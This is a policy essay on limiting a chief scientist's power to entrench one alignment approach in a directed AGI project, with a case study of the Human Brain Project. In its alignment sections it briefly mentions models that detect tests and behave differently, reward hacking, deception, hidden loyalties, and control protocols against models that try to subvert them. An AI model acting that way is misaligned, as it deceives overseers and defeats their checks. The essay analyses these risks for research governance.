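# Checks on a Chief Scientist's Authority in a Directed AGI Project

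## A directed AGI project and the authority of its chief scientist

A directed AGI project would be a single organisation, backed by one or more governments, that sets a central research plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses a demanding definition in which AGI is an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, at lower cost. No directed AGI project exists as of December 2026. Competing private companies build the most capable systems, and each chooses its own research priorities.

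In a directed project, the chief scientist would make many of those choices. The chief scientist is the person or small group who decides the project's research direction, whatever their title. The hardest decisions concern alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend and accept correction. Researchers disagree about how to achieve alignment, and some doubt that anyone can. A chief scientist who controlled the staff and computing power of the only project could in practice end that disagreement long before there was enough evidence to resolve it.

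### Proposals for a single project

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), scholars looking for a model for an AGI project usually turn to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund and run.

Those who invoke the Manhattan Project mostly want to reach AGI first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites that call and works out what safeguards a project under direct US government control would need, without endorsing such a project. Security is another motive. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without state help, companies may be unable to stop a determined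 government from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

The CERN proposals are civilian. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one AI project, for two practical reasons. The best safety and security engineers now work for competing employers, so each helps only one project, and a project far ahead of all others could spend more time on safety. Brundage admits that nobody has yet produced a plan detailed enough to answer the obvious doubts about feasibility. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a European plan from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Its programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, so the project would not be fully directed.

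Forethought prefers a less familiar precedent, Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. Members of an "Intelsat for AGI" would agree to stop training frontier models (the most capable ones) for AI research outside the project, and would hire one or more AI companies to do the project's work. The chief scientist might therefore be a contractor's employee.

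Many people reject the idea of a directed AGI project. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend an international deal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The AI Futures Project's plan would make all AI research public and have dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, so that no single project dominates.

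### Alignment and its rival agendas

The working definition of alignment is a compromise. A fuller definition would cover an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. Most current research therefore uses the narrower aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Researchers pursue that aim through several agendas, which compete for the same people and chips.

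The dominant technique is training on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. In a variant, Constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating by applying written principles. All the leading companies use the human-feedback technique, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). But approval is a poor measure of good behaviour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists flattery of the user and answers that are hard to check among the results.

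Research on scalable oversight starts from that second difficulty and looks for ways people, usually with help from AI, can supervise systems that outperform them at most of the relevant skills. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier company using the formal protocols from this research in production.

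Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model instead of its answers. In one proof of concept, such tools helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that these methods are not yet common, nor known to work as well as other kinds of evaluation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) acknowledges that a wrong or incomplete interpretation could create false confidence, and that the resources the work requires may grow faster than the models' capabilities.

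A fourth agenda is to prove mathematically that a model will satisfy certain safety conditions. Such a proof would be worth more than any number of passed tests. But current proofs assume that the model will be used under the same conditions in which it was tested, and nobody can scale them to large models.

Finally, AI control assumes that alignment may have failed. Its protocols aim to keep a model from doing harm even if the model tries to subvert them. Control is separate from alignment and complements it, but both draw on the same budget. Developers have begun to apply control techniques to AI agents in operation. However, *Comprehension Audits* points out that nobody has yet demonstrated a full argument that these techniques would make it acceptable to deploy a powerful and possibly misaligned system.

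Researchers disagree about whether any of these agendas will suffice, alone or in combination, and about how hard the problem is. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that no method can reliably guarantee alignment once a system meets open-ended conditions, so safety must come from continual adjustment between AI systems, people and institutions. A chief scientist who believed this would fund quite different research from one who expected feedback training to keep working.

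### Convergence and entrenchment

An alignment paradigm is a shared view of what the alignment problem is, which methods could solve it and what counts as progress. For a project's leadership, what counts as progress matters most. Suppose a new model passes every behavioural test. A researcher whose paradigm is feedback training would consider this a success. An interpretability researcher may give it little weight, because some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently when they are not. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that methods that shape only a model's outputs make it hard to produce evidence an outsider could verify. Whether the project records the same result as a milestone or an open question therefore depends on whose paradigm shaped its milestones.

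A paradigm is entrenched when it stays dominant because its backers control resources and judgement, whatever the evidence says. Entrenchment differs from justified convergence, in which a community drops weaker approaches because it has compared them with a better one. A chief scientist who backs the better approach, gives it most of the computing power and stays open to contrary results is doing the job properly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project give each agenda it pursues its own team, because it is unclear which agendas, if any, will yield results. The proposal allows for justified convergence, since the teams could later merge if one direction looked particularly promising.

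The two states can look identical from outside, because in both of them one agenda has nearly all the resources. They differ in what would happen if that agenda began to fail. The tests are whether the leader can name a result that would change the plan, whether anyone with a rival approach has the means to produce such a result, and whether someone other than the leader judges it. Where the answer is no, the process reinforces itself, because an agenda without computing power produces little, and its thin record then becomes the reason to give it no computing power. An entrenched paradigm may still be correct, but the project would be right by luck and would have no good way of finding out.

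### The case for a strong chief scientist

There are still strong reasons to give the chief scientist real power. CFG lists exceptional founding leadership among the prerequisites for its European institution, arguing that only internationally recognised figures could attract the talent and get such a venture through its politics. Someone also has to choose which training runs to do, since Forethought envisages runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and no budget could cover many of those at once. Research agendas depend on one another too. If one team changes how it trains a model, it changes what another team is trying to interpret, so without a common plan their results may not fit together. The project needs to make decisions quickly, including decisions to halt dangerous experiments. Forethought names bureaucracy as a main drawback of an international project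 and fears that it could lead to falling behind competitors, or to incompetence that ends in loss of control over the AI itself. Finally, when one identifiable person has made a decision, governments know whom to question and whom to dismiss. These are weaker reasons for leaving the chief scientist's power unchecked, and CFG itself asks for several ambitious research directions in parallel alongside its exceptional leaders.

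### Why a single project raises the risk

All research leaders favour some agendas over others. In a field with many employers and funders this does limited damage, because a researcher whose agenda is rejected at one company can take it to another, or to a university or a charitable foundation. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes such a field, with many agendas spread over several companies that each have their own safety teams. Under a scheme like "Intelsat for AGI", researchers would lose many of these alternatives. If the chief scientist rejected an agenda, its supporters could still publish theory or experiment on small models, but they would have nowhere else to train a frontier model, where testing the idea matters most.

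Outside scrutiny would also weaken. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that centralisation leaves fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and removes the pressure on developers to examine competitors' systems and publish safety research. Checks inside a single project would also be easier to reverse, because they would depend on policy rather than competitive survival. The paper's main concern is political, that a small group might use AGI to seize power, but the reasoning also applies to science. A company that bets on a poor alignment method risks embarrassment when a rival's method works better, a risk that a sole project would not face. Forethought very tentatively guessed that centralising would do more harm than good.

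The comparison somewhat overstates the variety in the present field, since having many employers does not guarantee many approaches. The leading companies all rely on feedback training, and Arb Research estimates that the safety team makes up under 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies. Commercial pressure probably favours alignment methods that also improve the product. If Brundage is right that a project with a clear lead would be under less time pressure, it could do slow, unfashionable work that no company in a race would fund. A directed project might then contain more variety than the market does. But this variety would last only as long as the chief scientist wanted it to, whereas no single person can cancel every minority agenda in a field of competitors. Hiring several companies to do the work would preserve some rivalry, though they would all answer to the same funder.

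### Five checks a charter could contain

A project's founders can limit this power without abolishing the post. A term limit sets a date by which the chief scientist must leave, so that a paradigm cannot depend on one person staying in office. Rotating leadership passes the post, at set intervals, among people from different research traditions. With an independent review board, experts outside the chief scientist's chain of command review the research direction. Protected dissent lets staff challenge that direction without risking their careers, and a stronger form also requires someone to investigate the disagreement and give a reasoned decision. A reserved share is a fixed part of the money, staff or computing power that the chief scientist cannot redirect. It goes to minority agendas, the lines of alignment research that the leadership does not favour, so that the project keeps testing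 rival approaches before it settles on one.

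## Finding which powers could fix one approach in place

Each of these checks limits only some of the chief scientist's powers. A term limit does not stop a leader from filling this year's review panels with allies, and a reserved share of computing power is of little use if the leader can dismiss the people who would have used it. Someone drafting a charter should therefore begin by auditing the powers. Six of them can fix one approach in place: hiring and dismissal, the allocation of money and computing power, the choice of reviewers, control of information and publication, the definition of success, and the choice of successor. For each, the drafter should establish who holds the power, who could block or reverse its use, and whether anyone who could do so depends on the holder for their job. A power the charter assigns to nobody will usually fall to whoever runs the project from day to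 day, so the drafter should treat it as unchecked.

### How each power can entrench a paradigm

The power to hire can gradually fix one approach in place. A chief scientist who believes in feedback training will tend to see people who are good at it as the best candidates, and can end up with a like-minded staff without any ill will. After a few rounds of hiring, few people on the staff can spot the method's weak points, and the next team leaders will come from the same group. The power to dismiss works faster, mostly because researchers who have seen a colleague lose a post over a question of method will hesitate to raise another.

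A leader can also hold back a line of work without dismissing anyone, by denying it staff and computing power. In January 2026 Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left the company after seven years. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. People close to Tworek said that the leadership rejected his appeals for more staff and computing power, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the company's existing language-model architecture more promising. He may have been right, but the leadership that judged the idea also controlled the resources needed to test it. The dispute was not about alignment, and Tworek, unlike a researcher in a sole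 project, could take his idea elsewhere.

Computing power is the scarcest resource, so its allocation probably matters most. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, and several people close to the company told The Irish Times that those working on anything other than language models often got nothing, or too little to validate their research. Too little may do more damage than nothing, because a weak result from an underpowered experiment counts against the idea. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research takes most of the company's computing power, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both accounts could be true, since hundreds of projects can share one underlying approach. Someone still has to choose among them, and Core Memory's podcast interview with Chen, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025),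 describes him ranking about 300 internal projects.

A promise of resources is a weak safeguard if the executives who made it also decide whether to honour it. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on aligning future systems more capable than people, never got close to the 20 percent of computing power the company had promised it, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). Several executives took part in refusing the team's requests for more, so an audit that looked only at the chief scientist would have missed their role.

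A review panel can make a leader's opinion look like independent evidence. Alignment researchers disagree about what good alignment research is, so a chief scientist who picks the panel can largely determine its verdict, even if every member is honest and eminent and none is pressured. Whoever writes the panel's instructions can also largely determine the verdict. For example, a panel asked only whether a team has met its milestones has no occasion to say that the milestones are wrong.

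Control of information determines who knows enough to disagree. An AGI project would have good reasons for secrecy, which makes secrecy an easy power to abuse. If the chief scientist classifies a disappointing result, outside experts will never see it, and other teams may not either. Brundage suggests testing a system in which each part of the project knows only some of its technical secrets, to limit the damage one leaker could do. Brundage also worries that too much compartmentalization could make outside trust impossible, and that a secretive project would lose useful technical criticism. Dividing knowledge this way might also leave the chief scientist as one of the few people able to compare all the research agendas.

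Whoever defines success decides in advance which results could embarrass the leadership. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep measuring how hard alignment is proving to be. Persistent trouble with deception, or with reward hacking (when a model scores well through a loophole instead of doing the task), would suggest that it is hard, while fixes that keep working in larger models would suggest that it is easier. These indicators are sensible, but interpreting them takes as much judgement as interpreting behavioural tests. CFG wants programmes so ambitious that the institution would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of them met their goals. Tolerating failure in this way is good for bold ideas, but it also lets a leader excuse a favoured programme's failure as a consequence of ambition and close another programme for the same result.

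A leader's influence can continue after they leave through the choice of a successor. When Ilya Sutskever left as OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024, the company replaced him with Pachocki, who was already its research director (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Sutskever publicly endorsed Pachocki (Fortune, 2024). This is not improper, and an internal candidate knows the work. But if a leader has spent years choosing deputies, promotion from within will tend to preserve the paradigm even when the leader has no formal say.

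The danger is greatest when one person holds several of these powers, as Henry Markram did in the early years of the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain.

### Three designs compared

Three published designs are detailed enough to audit, although none is a finished charter. CFG calls its blueprint a starting point, and Forethought expects many of its specifics to be wrong. In CFG's European institution, the closest role to a chief scientist is the Director of Research. That director works under an Executive Director, who can overrule any colleague. Hastings-Woodhouse refers to "project leadership" but does not describe a scientific director's post. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", the chief scientist would work for whichever company won the contract.

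| Power | CFG | Hastings-Woodhouse | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissal | Executive Director appoints and dismisses the other directors; member states appoint and can replace the Executive Director | No provision for research staff | No provision; falls to the contractor |
| Money and computing power | Leadership decides, above a 25% floor for foundational research | One team per agenda; nobody has the task of dividing resources between them | Members fund training runs; contractor divides resources between methods |
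| Choice of reviewers | Director of Research appoints programme panels; two advisory boards sit outside management | Separate audit team; a Board of outside experts | No provision |
| Information and publication | Leadership assigns security levels; parts of one board's audits become public | Staff must report dangerous capabilities to the Board, auditors and risk monitors | Members vote on releasing model weights; no provision for research findings |
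| Definition of success | Programme heads propose measures, panels advise, leadership approves | Board sets acceptable risk; no provision for judging research progress | Members vote on alignment targets; contractor judges the methods |
| Choice of successor | Executive Director chooses the next Director of Research | No provision | No provision; falls to the contractor |

### Boards that can only advise

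CFG proposes more oversight bodies than the other two, but its research leadership would keep most of the six powers. The top body is a board of political representatives from the member states, with votes partly weighted by investment. It appoints the Executive Director, receives quarterly reports and stays out of daily operations. The Executive Director picks the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations. CFG justifies this on grounds of efficiency, because a leader needs a team that works together. However, a Director of Research who came to doubt the Executive Director's favourite approach could lose the job without any vote by the member states.

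The Director of Research's power over reviewers is easier to miss. After the institution selects someone to run a programme, the Director appoints a panel of independent experts for it. The panel spends three months helping to refine the plan, then recommends to the leadership whether to approve it. It can then stay on to evaluate the programme for the Director. So the panel may judge a plan it helped to write, for the person who appointed it. CFG also wants each panel to match its programme's subject. This should protect an interpretability programme from reviewers who think interpretability is a waste of time, but it also means that no panel is responsible for comparing interpretability with other approaches.

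The Mission Alignment Board does not fill that gap, because it can only advise the Director of Research on the choice of programmes. Its name refers to the institution's mission, not to aligning AI systems. The board sits outside management, audits strategic matters and has some protection from management influence over what it publishes. Its members propose their own successors, subject to the member states' approval. This makes the board hard for management to capture, but it could preserve the members' own scientific preferences.

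The board would also draft a plan for adding new checks as AI becomes more capable. In one passage, CFG requires the Executive Director to approve this plan, which would let the director veto new limits on the director's own office. Another passage leaves final approval to the member states, and a charter should adopt that version.

CFG does protect programmes that have already won approval. Their heads can award grants and choose partners. Programmes run for five to seven years, and the leadership cannot add layers of management without the member states' permission. But the leadership assigns each programme's security level, and sensitive work would almost always go to in-house teams with very limited outside collaboration. Alignment research on the most capable models could easily count as sensitive. The Director of Security might object to needless secrecy, but owes the post to the Executive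 Director.

CFG's case against bureaucracy is a fair objection to checking every one of these decisions. It argues that public bodies often account for small sums in great detail while nobody can explain why a large programme began, and it blames added bureaucracy for a decline at DARPA, the US defence research agency. This is a good reason to leave programme heads alone, but not to leave the choice between alignment paradigms to the leadership, because few decisions in the institution would be more strategic.

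### Who decides that teams should merge

Hastings-Woodhouse protects variety more directly, through separate teams that could later merge. The teams would meet regularly to compare results, but the design does not specify who decides that one direction is promising enough for a merger. It comes closest when it assigns a list of decisions, including which safety agendas to pursue, to the Board, the safety teams, the project leadership and a Geopolitics Division that tracks rival countries. It does not specify which of the four makes which decision. The Board's main powers are to approve larger training runs and certain internal uses of models, so it could stop a dangerous training run. But it has no clear authority to stop the leadership from closing the team most likely to recognise the danger.

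If the leadership decides on mergers, it can close a minority agenda and call the closure a merger. The larger team's head would gain the staff and chips, and after a year or two of retraining, few people could still revive the smaller team's work. If every team must consent, a team with a failing agenda can keep its resources indefinitely. The Board would be a more independent judge of mergers, but it would need a wider remit and members who could assess a research programme's promise as well as a model's safety. A sensible clause would let teams merge by agreement and send contested mergers to someone outside the chief scientist's line of command. It would also have to cover the creation of teams, because Hastings-Woodhouse gives a team to each agenda the project "decides to pursue", and the leadership could avoid arguments about mergers by never creating the team.

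The internal audit is a better check. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on a group at Anthropic that tries to show by experiment how the company's own alignment techniques could fail. One option is a Special Inspector General, a post the US government has created for individual programmes such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general have a legal right to see agency records and can issue subpoenas. Auditors like these could look for evidence against the favoured technique without waiting for a rival team to produce it, but they would need enough computing power to run their own experiments. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the estimate did not come from people eager to proceed. Together with the Board's power to set acceptable levels of risk, this largely prevents the leadership from deciding whether a model is safe enough.

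An audit can show that a technique fails, but it does not supply a replacement. Research staff could still lose their posts, and rival teams could lose their chips, without any outside body's agreement. One provision might narrow this gap over time. The safety teams must draw up a plan for using AI systems as researchers, listing the safety agendas those systems will pursue, and the Board must approve it. The more of the research AI systems do, the closer the Board's approval comes to a vote on the research direction. However, the existing teams write the list, so an agenda without a team would have nobody to propose it.

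### What a vote on alignment targets leaves open

Forethought's strongest safeguard covers decisions about what the AI system should value. Governments that hold more than 1 percent of the investment sit on a board of governors and vote in proportion to their equity. The United States has 52 percent, so it can pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including those on alignment targets, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, meaning six of the nine countries Forethought names.

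The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the condition about founding members, which could let the United States set the targets by itself. Companies may buy up to 23 percent of the equity but cannot vote. If they bought the full 23 percent and the treaty counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, just over two-thirds.

Even with both conditions in place, the vote would not govern research, because an alignment target describes how the finished system should behave. Forethought's example is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. If every member voted for that target, the contractor could pursue it by rewarding impartial answers, training the model on written principles, or searching the model's internal computations for signs of a hidden loyalty. Two contractors could use different methods for the same target, and one contractor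 could keep its method however often the target changed.

The vote also would not establish what counts as proof. Thousands of impartial test answers would not rule out a hidden loyalty, and the governors would depend on the chief scientist to tell them whether the project had reached their target. They could reduce that dependence by writing a standard of evidence into the target, such as requiring the same result from two unrelated methods. The draft treaty requires extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control of the AI, but does not specify who chooses the tests.

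The governors would have some indirect influence, because the choice of contractor is also a major decision under the draft treaty, and the contractor would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. But replacing a company is a drastic way to settle a scientific disagreement, and if replacing it took the same majority as the original choice, the United States could block the change alone. A researcher in Tworek's position at OpenAI, one of the three companies Forethought suggests as possible contractors, could not appeal to the governors. The company would still control hiring, the division of resources between methods, internal review and the publication of findings.

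Brundage leaves a similar gap. He would invite governments and the public to help set rules for AI behaviour and decide how much risk to accept, but he lists how the project would decide its direction among the details still to be settled. He also expects "soft pressure to consolidate" as joint safety work shows which approaches and teams cope best. Converging this way could be justified, but someone would have to judge which ones had coped best, and he does not yet say who.

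The choice of successor is the least developed part of each of the three designs. CFG comes closest to an outside check, because the member states appoint the Executive Director, who appoints the Director of Research. The Hastings-Woodhouse design has no procedure for replacing the project's scientific leadership. Under Forethought's treaty, the governors would vote on which company does the work but would have no say in who leads its research.

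## The Human Brain Project, where a leader's approach was overturned

The Human Brain Project is the closest precedent for a fight over method inside a directed AGI project. In January 2013 the European Union chose to back the project, a ten-year programme of about €1 billion built around Henry Markram's plan to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. Two years later the project's board removed Markram's executive power and agreed to restore research he had cut. The project was not secret, and it was a consortium of universities and institutes rather than a single employer. Both differences matter because most of the pressure for change came from outside.

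### How one plan won the money

Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made his name in the 1990s by recording the electrical signals of two living neurons at once. He grew frustrated that neuroscientists published tens of thousands of studies a year without understanding the brain much better, and he wanted to combine their data in one working model. In 2009 he told a TED audience that the whole brain, with its 86 billion neurons, could be simulated within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*.

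The plan suited the European Commission, which was setting up a competition for "flagship" projects because it feared Europe was falling behind the United States in computing. Christoph Ebell, later the project's executive director, said people in meetings asked for a more exciting write-up, until even the scientists repeated the promises. A jury of 25, whose names the Commission kept secret, picked the brain project and a project on the material graphene from six finalists. The jury included at least one neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields, so hardly anyone on it was equipped to judge the plan's central scientific idea.

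Many neuroscience laboratories had already refused to join the project because they judged its approach too narrow. Their refusal did not correct the approach, and it left fewer sceptics inside the project when it began in October 2013.

### The cut and the open letter

Planning for the second phase began in January 2014, three months after the launch, and the disagreements surfaced at once. At the end of May, the executive committee, made up of Markram and two colleagues, cut several parts of the project from that phase, according to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*. One was cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain does things like making decisions and controlling emotion. Stanislas Dehaene, who ran that part and had won one of the field's major prizes that year, withdrew on 30 May, citing a lack of confidence in the management.

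The committee was in effect choosing between two ways of studying the brain. Markram's approach was bottom-up, starting from cells and their connections, while cognitive neuroscience starts from behaviour and works down. Cognitive neuroscientists were also among the people best able to check whether a simulated brain did anything a real one does. Critics doubted that it would, arguing that a perfect copy of the brain's hardware might explain nothing about memory or thought. The cut therefore removed both a rival to the favoured approach and a way to test it. An AGI project would do much the same if leaders who were committed to feedback training closed its interpretability team.

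On 7 July 2014, 154 scientists protested in an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They objected that the new plan dropped 18 laboratories, and they asked for a transparent review of the project's science and management before the Commission renewed its funding. Failing that, they wanted the money moved to grants for individual researchers. The Commission was paying only half of the €100 million annual budget. Member states had to provide the rest through competitive grants, and the signatories threatened not to apply for them. More than 800 people eventually signed.

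The Commission at first defended the project's right to set its own scientific scope, though it agreed to examine the management, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014). Markram quickly accepted a compromise from the project's advisory boards, under which subproject leaders would elect the chair and the executive committee, whose terms would be limited to three years. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist who helped organise the letter, thought the compromise did not address the main failing, which was that the project did not represent its members or the wider field.

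In September the project's board of directors got a new president, and that autumn a mediation began under Wolfgang Marquardt, the new head of Germany's Jülich Research Centre. Physik Journal (2014) reported that the mediators were to propose a new governance structure and a rebalanced scientific programme.

### What the mediators found

The mediation committee had 27 members, from inside and outside the project. It was less independent than press reports often suggested. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist on the committee, had signed the open letter, while Marquardt's institute housed one of the project's supercomputers. These interests conflicted, which may have made the verdict easier to accept. All but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point.

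The committee found that Markram chaired every decision-making, executive and management body in the project. He sat on all the advisory boards and also reported to them. He appointed the management team and led day-to-day management, according to the passage quoted in Scientific American's *Human Brain Project Needs a Rethink* (2015). He and two other scientists controlled the board that divided the money among 112 institutions, and some of that money went to their own projects. In the terms of a charter audit, he had a hand in hiring, money and review. The advisory boards knew of the tensions and had hoped to resolve them, but a board is badly placed to oppose the person it advises when that person is also a member.

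The committee judged it premature to try to simulate a whole human brain. It wanted the project to concentrate on software, hardware and data tools that other neuroscientists could use, and to test them on concrete problems such as how the brain handles spatial navigation. It also wanted cognitive and systems neuroscientists to help build and validate these tools. The committee thought the project was wrong to exclude research on non-human primates, which could bridge the gap between mouse and human brains. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024) lists other recommendations, including fewer priorities, goals achievable in the time available, and a part of the budget for open calls to outside groups.

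Most of the project's directors disliked this advice but accepted it. They told the mediators that it would turn a visionary project into an average one, and that simulation was the project's unique selling point.

### What changed, and when

Accounts disagree about the order of events in early 2015. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) dates the mediators' report to May and the end of the executive committee to some time after it. Reports from the time put the committee's end first. The directors voted to disband it on 26 February, and on 10 March Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) said the final report had been sent to them for approval. They adopted the recommendations on 18 March, according to Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project cognitive neurosciences once again at the centre*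 (2015). Research Professional News dates the report's publication to 19 March.

A 22-member board replaced the three-man committee, so the directors gave up the old structure before the public could read the case against it. By then, however, the mediation was nearly complete. A week later the Commission's own reviewers called for "simple, fair, and transparent" decision-making, according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*.

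The scientific changes took longer. In September 2015 four new projects in systems and cognitive neuroscience won €8 million in total through an open call, according to the Human Brain Project's (2015) slides for its funders. Every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years. Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* reported that the project also chose a few brain functions to begin with, including memory and the sleep–wake cycle. On 30 October the Commission committed to further funding in a signed agreement that also fixed the new governance. Some neuroscientists from the first phase still preferred to stay out and see how the project developed.

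Markram remained in the project but had no place in its executive leadership. By October 2015 he had stopped attending internal meetings, and the new management had ordered him not to talk to the press. The reformers had reason to want a single public message after years of exaggerated promises, but the order also restricted what Markram, who now held the minority view, could say in public.

### Markram's side

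Markram called the accusations of secrecy groundless and said that the critics spoke for a minority of the project's participants. He told the BBC that every new paradigm meets such difficulty because "some fight the inevitable change" (BBC's *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*). In 2023, he said that the parties had also been arguing over how to divide the funding, and that some neuroscientists had not been ready to unite under a single vision.

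Markram's approach was defensible. The Commission had created the flagships to promote computing technology, so a committee that put simulation ahead of cognitive experiments could say that it was keeping to its brief. Many of the critics also had an interest in the outcome, since they could have competed for the individual grants they proposed as an alternative. Karlheinz Meier, the physicist who headed the computing section, said that his people were happy and suggested that biologists were less used to projects of this size. The plan was also not Markram's alone. *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, a participant's response to a film about Markram, says that the project also absorbed an older line of European research on brain-inspired computers, along with nearly all the partners in that research.

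The argument about paradigms is weaker. Scientists resist wrong new ideas as well as right ones, so their resistance is not evidence that an idea is right. Results would have been a better answer, but in 2014 Markram still had not published a comprehensive peer-reviewed account of Blue Brain, the smaller simulation of rat brain tissue he had started in 2005. Outsiders therefore had little evidence for judging whether the method was ready for a human brain.

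He could fairly say that nobody completed the experiment. The mediators rejected whole-brain simulation on expert judgement, which is sometimes wrong, without a decisive failed test. A project that overrules its chief scientist in this way may occasionally give up a correct approach.

### The verdict after ten years

Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts who assessed the full ten years for the Commission, judged the project very favourably. They found that it had responded fully to the mediators' scientific recommendations and had moved away from centralised decision-making. The project's main product is EBRAINS, a digital platform where researchers share brain data and run simulations. The panel also praised a detailed atlas of the human brain and a method of simulating individual patients' brains to plan epilepsy surgery, which was then in a clinical trial. It acknowledged that the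 human brain is still not fully understood and that the early quarrels had left the field partly polarised.

The verdict should carry somewhat less weight because the Commission was having its own flagship assessed, and the project had set the 15 performance indicators, nine of which it exceeded. Other scientists were more critical in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist and member of the project, had hoped for a comprehensive picture but said "I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and saw none. The project never simulated a whole human brain. It received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU.

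Disputes at the top continued under the new structure. Ebell resigned in August 2018, and he and the Lausanne institute cited differences over governance and strategy in a joint statement, according to BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018).

It is hard to tell whether the reform caused the later successes. In the reform's favour, Pipa and colleagues credit many influential publications to "co-design" projects, which the consortium introduced after the mediation to make scientists and engineers develop tools together. The project also brought back the top-down research that the executive committee had cut, and combined it with simulation. But some of the best work began before the reform. Researchers published BigBrain, the high-resolution reconstruction that forms part of the atlas, in 2013. The research on brain-inspired chips continued almost unchanged from the start of the project. The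 original grant proposal also promised a shared computing infrastructure, which is roughly what EBRAINS became.

There was no second Human Brain Project in which Markram kept control, so the nearest comparison is the graphene flagship, which the same jury chose and the same Commission funded. Its leaders coordinated an open network loosely and avoided controversy. However, they had a well-defined engineering task, so their success cannot be attributed entirely to the looser structure. The Human Brain Project supports a more modest conclusion, that a large research programme can remove its founding scientist from power and still produce useful work. This matters because a founder's supporters may argue that the project cannot survive without its founder.

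### Why the critics could win

The critics worked for universities and institutes across Europe, so the executive committee could withdraw their project funding for speaking out but could not dismiss them. The project also needed their cooperation, because half its budget depended on partners winning national grants. Most of the experts in a sole AGI project, by contrast, would be its own employees. They could threaten to resign together, but that threat would weaken as AI systems took over more of the research.

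It also helped that the critics came from a large, established field and that the people the committee had cut included a prizewinner. Supporters of an alignment agenda with a few dozen researchers could not collect 800 signatures, however good their arguments.

The critics could appeal to the project's public funder, the European Commission. Their letter arrived when the Commission was about to review the first phase and decide on funding for the second. Yet the Commission had not insisted on the usual checks when it set up the project, and it was slow to see the problem. According to Scientific American, the reforms would probably not have come without the revolt. The US National Institute of Mental Health handled similar doubts about its own brain initiative better. It put the initiative on hold while 15 leading experts spent a year defining the research, with public workshops, before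 the teams began.

A directed AGI project would also have public funders, but a government that believed it was in a race would hesitate to withhold money over a dispute about method.

Openness may have mattered most. Outside neuroscientists knew what Markram had promised and what his committee had cut. They could argue their case in the press, and everyone could eventually read the mediators' report. If a secret AGI project closed an alignment team, independent scientists might never hear of it and so could not warn the funder. A charter could require the project to report such closures to its funders and to security-cleared scientists outside the project. The brain project did not test whether such reports could substitute for openness. Its critics had secure jobs, a public funder and open information, so the case does not show whether they could have won with only one or two of these.

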